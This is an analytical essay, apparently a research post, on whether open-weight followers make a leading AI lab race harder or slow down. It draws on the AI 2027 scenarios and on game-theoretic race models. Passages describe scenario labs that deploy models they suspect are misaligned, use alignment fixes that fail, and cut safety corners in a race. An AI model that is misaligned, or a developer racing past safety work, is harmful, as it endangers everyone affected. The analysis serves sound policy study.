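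In the slowdown ending, the safety work uses up OpenBrain's whole lead in about two months, and OpenBrain can finish it only with computers taken from its competitors. A commenter on LessWrong points out that if the United States sold more chips to China, OpenBrain's safe system might end up weaker than DeepCent's unsafe one. DeepCent, the follower, cuts more corners than OpenBrain in this ending. It suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks a quick alignment method that needs few resources and seems convincing to the people in the room, and the method fails.

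### The missing open models

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, a LessWrong post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ...*, complained that the leading scenarios ignore open models or treat them as a side issue. Besides *AI 2027*, the post covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, which doesn't mention open models. Aschenbrenner did discuss them, but he expected them to fall further behind because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. The post responded that the gap seemed, if anything, to be closing, and cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were only about a year behind.

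The critic also claims that open models never appear in *AI 2027*. That is slightly unfair to its current text, which has the open-weight model of early 2026. But the model appears in half a sentence and has no successors in a story that runs into the 2030s. The post has three main objections to this:

- Developers can do much less to limit the harm from a model once anyone can download it.
- Open models reach states and groups that could never train a frontier model themselves, including some that want to do harm.
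- A slowdown at the frontier may make open models more dangerous, because the world has to wait longer for more advanced AI that could defend against them.

The last objection matters most to a leader deciding how to use its lead. If the leader delays its next model by a year to work on alignment, but followers keep going and publish their weights, the public gets a comparable model anyway, perhaps before the leader has anything better to protect people with. The extra year would still make the leader's own systems safer, but it would help everyone else less than the leader had hoped.

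The critic supports this with dates from the scenario. In February 2028, OpenBrain's Safer-3 can plan the creation of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that could destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, almost anyone could have the same plan by February 2029. The critic asks why the scenario treats this capability as terrifying in 2028 but doesn't mention it a year later, when open models would have it.

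Kokotajlo replied several times beneath the post. He argued that through 2027, open models would not be good enough to make a supervirus on their own, and that few groups want one. He said he would worry a lot more if convinced that about ten groups had the motive and lacked only the know-how. He thought some minor lab might release an open equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028, although the obvious risks might deter it. By then, he thought, an army of superintelligent systems would probably find any terrorists who used the model, and could limit the damage if it did not find them. He said he was not confident of this, and encouraged the critic to write a rival scenario.

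Kokotajlo's most general reply was that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI does the research that produces better AI and progress keeps accelerating, it is so long that "it means irrelevance". The critic asked for a survey or a paper in support. Kokotajlo said that it depended on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from doing good research to superintelligence, and referred to the research behind the scenario. He said he would not have trusted a survey, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question. He also said that he and his co-authors had very little space. In the race ending, he said, OpenBrain would realistically strike first at any rival that was a real threat, but probably no rival would be.

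### How far the reply holds

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September 2027, and every copy of it is better at AI research than any human. A follower one year behind would have something like Agent-1, which at best doubles the pace of research on algorithms. That is close to irrelevant against Agent-4, as Kokotajlo says.

A follower six months behind would have something like the Agent-3 of March 2027, which programs better than any person and speeds up the same research fourfold. Publishing that model would matter even though most people who downloaded it would lack the computers to make full use of it. OpenBrain runs about 200,000 copies on 6% of its computing power, and a government or a large company might have enough computers to use the model fully. So even if the takeoff is as fast as the scenario describes, the reply holds only if the lag is closer to twelve months than to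 six, and ChinaTalk already estimates a lag of six to seven months for Chinese labs.

A slower takeoff weakens it more. AI 2027 allows for the plausible case that the main events of 2027 take up to about five times longer. At that speed, a follower twelve months behind would have as much ground to make up as one 2.4 months behind in the published story. The open follower that the scenario leaves out would then be about as close as DeepCent, which is two months behind when the committee votes and whose closeness is the main argument against slowing down.

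The lag may also depend on how much training it takes to copy an advance. One commenter notes that many labs copied "reasoning", a way of training models to work through a problem in steps, within a few months and sometimes for less than $5,000. Another advance like that could spread to open models quickly even while the frontier was moving fast, but one that needed an enormous training run would take longer.

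If Kokotajlo is right, neither prediction about open followers applies in the last months before superintelligence. An open model too far behind to matter neither threatens the leader's position nor makes first place less valuable. The leader would instead watch its closest rivals with closed models. The exchange under the post barely touches on this because the critic is mainly worried about what people would do with open models, not how the leader would react to them.

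Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about how far the leader is ahead of its closed rivals. Another critic had objected to merging all the American labs into one front-runner, arguing that no lab can get far ahead because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results. Kokotajlo replied that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as more neck and neck than he had realised, though he still thought it reasonable to expect one company to be a couple of months ahead in a few years. The scenario team's own comparison of its forecast with events put the lead between the top American companies at zero to two months, instead of three to nine. A reader doubted that any company was in the lead, because each was ahead in different areas.

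This correction strengthens the intensifying story but makes open followers less important to it. A leader with a closed rival one month behind already has almost no safety margin, so an open follower six months behind can't shrink it much. The follower could still affect what the leader earns, a possibility *AI 2027* hardly explores.

### A lead replaced by a treaty

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, this one a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries scale up slowly, so development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

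Kokotajlo's reply to the critic does not apply if superintelligence is delayed. An open follower one year behind may not matter if superintelligence arrives within the year, but under Plan A the follower would have years to reach dangerous capabilities, with no army of superintelligent systems to deal with the results. Such a treaty therefore has to cover open weights. The two governments could forbid companies to publish models above a certain capability level, but a lab in a third country might still do so. Otherwise, they would have to keep the frontier itself below the level at which a published model would be a serious danger.

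Readers of Plan A have argued about whether researchers should keep publishing their methods. One quotes a rule that would make AI companies' ideas completely public, and fears that somebody will then discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, where limits on large data centres would not catch it. Another thinks this is unlikely because about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. One of the scenario's authors defends openness because restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. A third reader points out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, and asks how the deal would survive that.

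A rule that made all methods public would nearly eliminate leads by design. Companies would differ mainly in computing power, which governments can see and limit more easily than ideas. Nobody could gain much by racing to a discovery that everyone would soon share, so Plan A comes closer to the relaxing prediction than the other scenarios do. But its companies slow down under an agreement between governments, not because a leader looks at its rivals and decides that its lead isn't worth defending.

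The plan may also need the old kind of lead. According to one reader, it assumes that the treaty will eventually fall apart and the arms race will resume. On this reading, the treaty slowdown is meant to get alignment research far enough ahead before that happens.

### Level or well ahead in 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, from May 2026, contrasts two futures. In one, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, American and Chinese labs are nearly even, which Anthropic expects to discourage testing before release.

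That expectation is believable, but it covers only half of the comparison. To conclude that a larger American lead would make AI safer, we would also need to know that companies with a lead of 12 to 24 months would test more. OpenBrain leads its American rivals by up to nine months but puts 10 of its 200 best-informed researchers on alignment. Anthropic would also benefit from a larger American lead, so it has a commercial reason to find the first future attractive.

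Open weights play a limited part in Anthropic's comparison, which mainly concerns how close the Chinese labs are to the leader. A Chinese lab level with the leader would put the leader under pressure whether or not the Chinese lab published its weights.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges five scenarios by how fast AI advances and how concentrated its development is. These two scales help explain why *AI 2027* and the relaxing prediction seem to assume different conditions. If progress is fast and concentrated, as in *AI 2027*, the leader may gain the rewards of being first before an open copy appears. If progress is slow and spread over many labs, open copies appear while the original is still on sale, so the leader has less reason to make sacrifices to be first. Fast progress among many labs looks like the worst combination for safety, because the reward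 for being first is large and no lab has time to spare. With slow progress and one dominant company, the leader has plenty of time for safety work, and an open follower would mostly threaten its profits.

### Does any leader relax?

The table compares the scenarios that give enough detail about leads.

| Scenario | Size of the lead | Who follows | Open weights | What the leader does | Prediction it fits |
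|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, up to the vote | 3–9 months over US rivals; six, then two, over DeepCent | Other US labs and DeepCent | One model, in early 2026 | Automates its research and releases models when rivals catch up | Intensifying |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two months over DeepCent, then three | DeepCent | None mentioned | Makes quick fixes and carries on | Intensifying at first, but the leader still races as its lead grows |
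| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Two months, then none, then a small lead again | DeepCent | None mentioned | Spends the whole lead on safety, then rebuilds it with rivals' computers | Neither: it slows despite a close rival |
| Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Expected to widen | Other labs, other countries and open models | Yes, but falling behind | Keeps its methods secret | Neither: open followers drop out of contention |
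| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | Matters less under a treaty | Companies in several countries | A treaty would have to cover them | Slows down under a US–China agreement | Neither: governments impose the pace |
| Anthropic, *2028* | 12–24 months, or almost none | Chinese labs | Best Chinese models seem to stay closed | If almost level, tests less before release | Intensifying |

No leader in these scenarios treats being unable to protect its lead as a reason to relax. The closest case is the theft of Agent-2, and OpenBrain responds by guarding its next model better.

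This absence is weak evidence against the prediction that fast followers reduce the leader's incentive to cut corners, because the scenario's assumptions leave little room for that effect. In *AI 2027*, officials believe that whoever wins will control the future. With a prize that large, winning would stay attractive unless a rival could copy the leader's work almost at once. *AI 2027* also has China catch up by stealing weights and secrets, which the leader can try to prevent, whereas it can't prevent a competitor from publishing its own model.

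One of the scenario's stated lessons is that an international race will lead to cut corners on safety. In the story, this follows from a belief about the prize that was written into the characters. A different belief could have led the same committee to accept China's offer. The story does show that there is no contradiction in a leader being ahead and reckless, in a leader losing its whole lead to safety work and recovering, or in a frightened committee voting either way on the same facts. It doesn't show how often real leaders would do any of this.

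A scenario testing the relaxing prediction could start in early 2026, when an open model matches Agent-0. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $35 billion that year and spends $40 billion on computing, so it depends on investors who expect the next model to be profitable. If customers moved to the open model and investors concluded that every later advance would be free within eight months, OpenBrain might have to build Agent-2 with less money, and would reach the dangerous stage later. It would also have to choose which staff to keep, and cutting ten alignment researchers who bring in no revenue would be an easy way to save money.

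## Race models with a single decisive prize

In *AI 2027*, officials race because they believe that whoever wins will control the future. Several game-theoretic models assume a similar prize, which one racer wins permanently, and calculate how much safety the racers would give up to get it. An open-weight follower could change the result by being close behind the leader or by making defeat less harmful to the loser.

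### The leader's safety in a simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

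A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety are measured in the same units, so a runner-up that trails by 0.1 in capability can catch up by accepting a probability of success 0.1 lower than the leader's.

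Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the runner-up. It therefore stays behind as long as

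*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with very little explanation. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model and add that the runner-up's safety is (1 − *e*)*D*/*e*. This is *D* below the leader's safety, so their scores are tied, and the derivation assumes that the leader wins ties. The leader can't be any more careful without losing first place, and the runner-up doesn't think winning is worth any more risk.

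With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the gap narrows to 0.1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader still knows how to build a safe AI, but if it kept its safety at 0.8, the runner-up would overtake it, because overtaking would give the runner-up an expected payoff of 0.7 and staying behind only 0.4.

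### Open weights and the cost of losing

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss open weights, so applying their formula to open followers extends their argument. Suppose that open diffusion narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 but also makes losing less bad, because the loser can soon use an AI similar to the winner's. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the leader's safety returns to 0.8, because the gap and the enmity have both fallen to a quarter of what they were. The leader cuts corners if enmity falls by a smaller proportion than the gap, and can be more careful than before if it falls by a larger one.

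An enmity of 0.125 is a demanding requirement, because the runner-up would have to value the leader's success 87.5% as much as its own, instead of 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the enmity in their formula is the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. The prediction that the leader will relax is about how much the leader gains from being first. In this model, that gain doesn't affect the leader's safety, because the leader would still rather win than lose to a less careful team. The leader can relax only if the runner-up has less to gain from overtaking.

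A follower might have less to gain from winning because it expects to get a copy of the leader's AI soon after losing, by distilling it, stealing it or downloading another lab's imitation. Winning might also be worth less to it because it would publish its own AI and give away much of the value. If losing is worth 0.5 to the follower and winning is worth 0.6 instead of 1, its effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. But publishing has this effect only if the follower would release an AI good enough to win the race. Anthropic's report that Chinese labs already seem to keep their best models to themselves is a reason to doubt that it would.

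The closest published parallel is *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which adds to the same race a promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. By the paper's formula, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.125 requires the winner to give away three quarters of the prize if the teams value the donations as highly as their own profits. If they value the donations only 60% as highly, the share rises to five sixths. Open copies would probably have to spread a similar share of the benefits to have the same effect, and nobody can promise the runner-up in advance that they will.

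Emery-Xu and colleagues also distinguish enmity between established rivals from enmity that arises because the technology would leave the loser much weaker. They suggest that the United States would not have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain, and that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners over a slightly better fighter jet. An open copy of the winner's AI might leave the loser less weak, but it would do little to reduce hostility that already existed.

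The copy also has to arrive before the winner has collected most of the prize. Otherwise, open diffusion could narrow the gap but barely change enmity, which is the worst combination in the model.

### More teams and better information

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its gap over the runner-up. Adding teams still makes the race more dangerous, because the top two capabilities are usually closer together when more teams draw theirs at random. The table shows the probability of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2.

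| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability only | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 23% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win. If each team knows only its own capabilities, the weak teams cut corners, so a team that cuts corners wins only when all the teams are weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

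These patterns have exceptions. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and each team knows only its own, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because the winner is less likely to be weak. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.4, publishing them lowers the risk in a two-team race from 82% to 73%.

If an open release helps only the labs behind the runner-up, the leader's gap over the runner-up doesn't change, so in this race model its safety doesn't either. But the leader can test the released AI model, which moves the race closer to the case where capabilities are public. The leader can then be more careful if it finds that the gap is large, but has to be less careful if it finds that the gap is small.

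In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states instead of several teams, and let luck affect who wins. Their measure of decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a higher score improves the chance of winning. When *m* is low, giving up safety gains a state very little, so both are careful. When *m* is high, the race approaches the one that produced the *D*/*e* formula. A leader with a gap of 0.1 might therefore choose a safety level well above 0.2 if luck plays a large part.

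Decisiveness also affects whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness, *m*, is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if the new technology is a variation on an existing one. That condition fits labs training larger versions of familiar models better than labs searching for an unpredictable discovery.

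They illustrate the effect of information with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the space race, everyone learned how advanced the Soviet Union was when it launched Sputnik, and the United States sped up a satellite project it had not treated as urgent.

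The missile case suggests one benefit of open weights, because nobody can exaggerate the abilities of a model that rivals can download and test. Sputnik suggests a drawback, because when a close rival publicly showed what it could do, the other side hurried. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and both are mainly about how fast governments built things, so they don't show how much safety either side gave up.

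Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each state benefits less from its own caution. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, a state's safety can fall to 55% of what it would otherwise choose. This version suits open-weight followers better, because people can keep using a follower's published model after another lab wins.

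### A follower willing to gamble

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the runner-up never wins, so its own recklessness does no damage. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), gives the runner-up a real chance of winning. Two states learn about a dangerous technology in three steps, and both have the same chance of moving up a step in each period. At any point a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, from the second step, use a weaker version it understands better. On the third step the technology is perfectly safe.

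Catching up can make a laggard much less dangerous. In one of their numerical examples, a state below the third step has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it uses its most powerful version, but only a 1% chance with a version one step weaker. A laggard on the first step has only the basic version, so it faces the 11% risk. If it catches up with a leader on the second step, it can use a version as powerful as the basic one with a 1% risk.

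Whether the laggard's catching up raises the overall risk depends on how badly it wants to win and how well its basic version works. If both enmity and performance are high, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and the overall risk falls when it catches up. If either is lower, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using the technology, so the overall risk rises when it catches up. With very low enmity, both states wait until the technology is safe.

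According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a closer race is therefore not always more dangerous. The most dangerous laggard is close enough to have a chance if it takes risks but too far behind to win if it is careful. A leader facing such a laggard may also take more risks, to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

The effect of an open release therefore depends on how far behind the labs that use it were. A strong open model could bring a lab that had no hope of winning close enough that gambling on safety makes sense. It could also help a lab already in that position draw level and become more cautious. Stafford and colleagues expect both effects if spying makes it impossible for great powers to keep secrets from one another. They also suspect that more competitors would increase the risk, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting, and that a state with a temporary advantage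 would be tempted to use it at once.

All of this requires that a less advanced system can still win the prize. A follower six months behind has a reason to gamble only if its current system could beat the leader's. If AI research is accelerating as fast as in *AI 2027*, it probably couldn't, and the follower would be too far behind to pose this danger.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20% a laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% would lead to so many more attempts that the overall chance of disaster would rise. The outside safety research that open models make possible could have this effect if it made labs just confident enough to use systems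 they would otherwise have held back. This is less of a worry at higher enmity, because states would be using their most powerful versions anyway.

A leader could also attach conditions to the knowledge it shares. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Open release has no such condition, and it may make a pact harder to reach, because a laggard that can download something similar from another lab has less reason to accept the leader's terms.

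### A disaster that everyone shares

It seems natural to expect that if the possible disaster were bad enough, both sides would slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't make them slow down if they expect to share the disaster whoever causes it. Two equally capable countries can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise causes ruin that costs each of them *R*. If it is safe, the country that deployed second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

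- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*R* − *I*
- Coming second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*R*

A country faces the same expected loss from ruin whether it deploys first or comes second, so that loss does not affect its choice between the two. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is better than coming second whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*R*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a country deploys there even though it expects to lose by doing so.

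If the cost is 10, the chance of success is 50% and ruin brings a loss of 100, the suicide region covers AGI values from 20 to 120. At a value of 100, a country expects to lose 10 if it deploys first and 50 if its rival does, so it deploys. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the top of the region to 220 and leaves the bottom at 20.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the rival will deploy if the country doesn't. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than losing 10. Tan justifies the assumption by treating the race as already under way. He contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins if the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan's model therefore shows why fear of ruin may not restrain a country that is sure its rival will deploy, but it doesn't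 rule out mutual restraint if each country could verify what the other was doing.

According to Tan, verification helps only in some situations. A leader that can confirm its rival is years from being able to deploy can ignore the rival and weigh the risks properly, as advocates of a secure lead hope. But near the end of the race, a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

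A country has more reason to race if it thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose the country in the example thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 30% chance. Letting the rival go first then raises the probability of a disaster, valued as a loss of 100, by 20 percentage points, which adds 20 to the expected benefit of deploying first. The worse the country thinks the disaster would be, the stronger this incentive becomes. A lab that considers itself the most careful could likewise race against open-weight followers because it takes the danger seriously.

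Sharing the prize raises the bottom of the suicide region, because the value at which deploying first becomes attractive is *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). In the example, it rises from 20 to 100 if the country that comes second gets 40% of the value. Eliminating the region would require giving that country about 45%, close to an equal split. Tan has in mind a treaty that redistributes the gains, and doesn't treat open weights as a way of sharing them.

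Open copying could have a similar effect, though this again extends Tan's model. The bottom of the region depends on the difference between what the two countries receive, so it rises to 100 whether they split the value 60–40 or the winner keeps 20% and the public gets the rest. In this model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's own gain from winning matters, and the relaxing prediction applies directly. But Tan's two countries are equally close to AGI, so his model can't show whether the smaller prize would make up for a smaller lead.

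### What these models leave out

The leader in Stafford and Trager's pact can choose to share discoveries, but none of the other models lets a follower learn from the leader. Armstrong and colleagues, and Emery-Xu and colleagues, set each racer's capability before the race begins. Stafford and colleagues allow progress during the race, but each state's chance of advancing doesn't depend on what the other does. These other models therefore omit how a leader that slows down also slows a follower that copies it. If the follower relies heavily on copying, they probably exaggerate the leader's risk in taking time for safety.

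Racers in these models also earn nothing before the finish, so an open-weight rival can't slow the leader by taking its income or push it to release a better AI system sooner. Either effect would change how close the race was when a lab reached a decisive capability. Models with flow profit can represent both effects.

Finally, nobody in these models publishes or copies the winner's system. The modeller chooses the values for enmity and the follower's share of the prize, so we can use the models to calculate how far open diffusion would have to change those values, but not whether it would. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.125. A calculated equilibrium also does not show that real people would choose it, though experiments on race games can partly test this.

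## Race models in which competition continues and leads are copied

Labs sell their models while they compete, and a lab that falls behind one year can lead again the next. Some economic models represent this by replacing the single prize with flow profit, which labs earn throughout the race. The relaxing prediction, that followers weaken the leader's incentive to cut corners, fits these models better than it fits winner-takes-all models, because a follower that copies the leader takes away some of the income that makes leading worthwhile. In Armstrong and colleagues' winner-takes-all race, the leader's gain from winning had no effect on its safety.

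### How copying reduces the value of an advance

Suppose a customer would pay $10 a day for the leader's current model and $6 for the best open one. Under the formula in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, the leader can charge the difference, $4 a day. Upgrading to a model worth $14 a day would let it charge $8. If no better open model appears, the upgrade earns an extra $1,460 per customer over a year. If an open model as good as the upgraded one appears after six months, the leader can charge nothing from then on, and the upgrade earns an extra $730. If the open model appears after one month, the upgrade earns about $120. An upgrade that cost $500 per customer to develop would pay for itself with a six-month lead but not with a one-month lead.

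The prediction that copying relaxes the race is strongest when the lag between leader and follower is close to zero. The return on each advance then nearly disappears, and a leader interested only in money would stop funding new ones. The post contrasts this with intellectual property law, which protects inventors' earnings so that they keep inventing. With fewer upgrades, capability would grow more slowly and safety research would have more time to catch up.

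But suppose the leader has already built the upgrade and is considering another month of testing before release. If the open copy will appear on a fixed date, the delay costs the leader about $120 per customer, whether that date is six months away or twelve. The earlier date reduces the value of the upgrade but not the cost of the delay. If the copy will instead appear six months after the leader's release, whenever that is, the delay only postpones the same six months of income. A short lead could therefore stop the leader from building some upgrades without making it less hurried to release the rest, unless the follower needs the leader's release to make its copy.

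### Escaping a rival or giving up

Economists have found that competition has two opposing effects on innovation in ordinary industries. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied the patents of British firms and found an inverted U, in which innovation rises as competition increases from a low level, then falls as competition becomes intense. They argue that competition encourages innovation among firms that are neck and neck, because level rivals compete away each other's profits and a firm can escape this by getting ahead. It discourages innovation among laggards, because catching up would only leave them level with a rival and earning little profit.

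A leader with a close follower is in nearly the same position as a neck-and-neck firm, so the escape effect favours the prediction that fast followers intensify the race. The prediction that they relax it requires a discouraged leader, but the discouraged firms in Aghion and colleagues' model are laggards. A leader would be discouraged for a similar reason only if the follower copied so fast that getting ahead no longer let the leader escape competition.

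The model also predicts that firms will be level less often as competition increases, so discouraged followers could fall further behind and put less pressure on the leader. That is less likely if the followers don't depend on selling their models, as with a company that publishes weights to create demand for its other products. The study measured innovation, so it can help predict how fast a leader will move, but not how much testing it will skip.

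### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh include both profit and danger. Let *A* be a firm's own capability and *B* its rival's. Until a disaster happens, the firm earns a flow profit of

exp(*αA* − *βB*),

where *α* measures how much its own progress raises its profit and *β* how much its rival's progress lowers it. They assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more when both advance equally. If a unit of time is a year and *α* is 2, a firm that races for a year while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by about 7.4. If *β* is 1, a year of racing by the rival divides that profit by about 2.7.

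The safety threshold advances at a fixed speed *g*, and a racing firm advances at speed 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time) that stays the same or grows as the more capable firm moves further above. In the model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace.

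They then compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may race for a while, but then pauses until either its rival or the safety threshold reaches it. Once level with each other and with the threshold, both firms advance at speed *g*. If the frontier is already too far above the threshold, they race, because they would give up too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

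A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it at any point. Theorem 1 shows which patterns are equilibria for a given effective hazard. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the true risk.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level with the threshold will not pace for good |
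| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that race together with two that pace together. Their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β* if they race and at *g* times that rate if they pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to growth, and is worth the danger only if the hazard is lower than this. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. A leader that slows to speed *g* loses (1 − *g*)*α* of growth, and *β* doesn't appear in this loss because the rival does the same damage either way.

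In one of the paper's examples, a leader is level with the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. The values are *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paces until the rival catches up and both then race, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Pacing lowers its earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make it race.

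The same formulas give about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do when they are level. On these numbers, the leader does better by slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will then pace. An open-weight lab could pace its own training, but it couldn't make the people who download its model do the same.

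Fudenberg and Koh also show how the threat of a race can keep two firms at a slow pace. Each firm goes slowly as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. The threat is weaker if a firm can keep a new model secret for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of hazards, the slow pace lasts only if this lag between developing a model and deploying it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a lab's internal models could shorten the lag.

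### Adding a cheap open substitute

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss open weights, so applying their model to open followers extends it. An open substitute might increase *β*, because customers leave the leader more readily when the alternative costs almost nothing. Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold, *α* is 2, *g* is 0.5, and the substitute raises *β* from 1 to 1.5.

| | *β* = 1 | *β* = 1.5 |
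|---|---|---|
| Lowest hazard at which both firms may pace | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hazard above which a leader slows even if its rival always races | 1 | 1 |
| Longest secrecy that pacing can survive, at a hazard of 0.6 | 32 days | 79 days |

The bottom row also assumes a discount rate of 3, as in the paper's example, and time measured in years. Hazards of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 then mean 22%, 39% and 63% chances of disaster in a year.

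The substitute makes mutual pacing possible at half the previous hazard. The two firms' gains from racing together mostly cancel out, so they give up less by slowing down together. If *β* were almost as large as *α*, they could pace at almost any level of hazard. This is the relaxing prediction in mathematical form, but it establishes only that pacing becomes possible. Between the cutoffs, racing is still an equilibrium, so two firms that expect each other to race will both race.

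If the follower always races, the substitute leaves the leader's cutoff at 1, because the follower takes the same share of the leader's profit whether or not the leader slows down. Many people who worry about open followers have this kind in mind, such as a lab in a country that rejects pacing.

Copying could also reduce *α*, the leader's return on its own progress. In the $14 example, the leader has only a few months to profit from its upgrade, so the upgrade is less valuable regardless of how the follower affects existing sales. If *α* falls from 2 to 1.5 and *β* stays at 1, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.75. The leader would then slow down at a lower hazard, even against a follower that always races. The relaxing prediction is therefore stronger if open models shorten the time the leader has to profit from an advance than if they only take customers from its existing models.

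Safety research has a similar effect. If outsiders studying open weights raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.6, with *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

### A follower that slows when the leader slows

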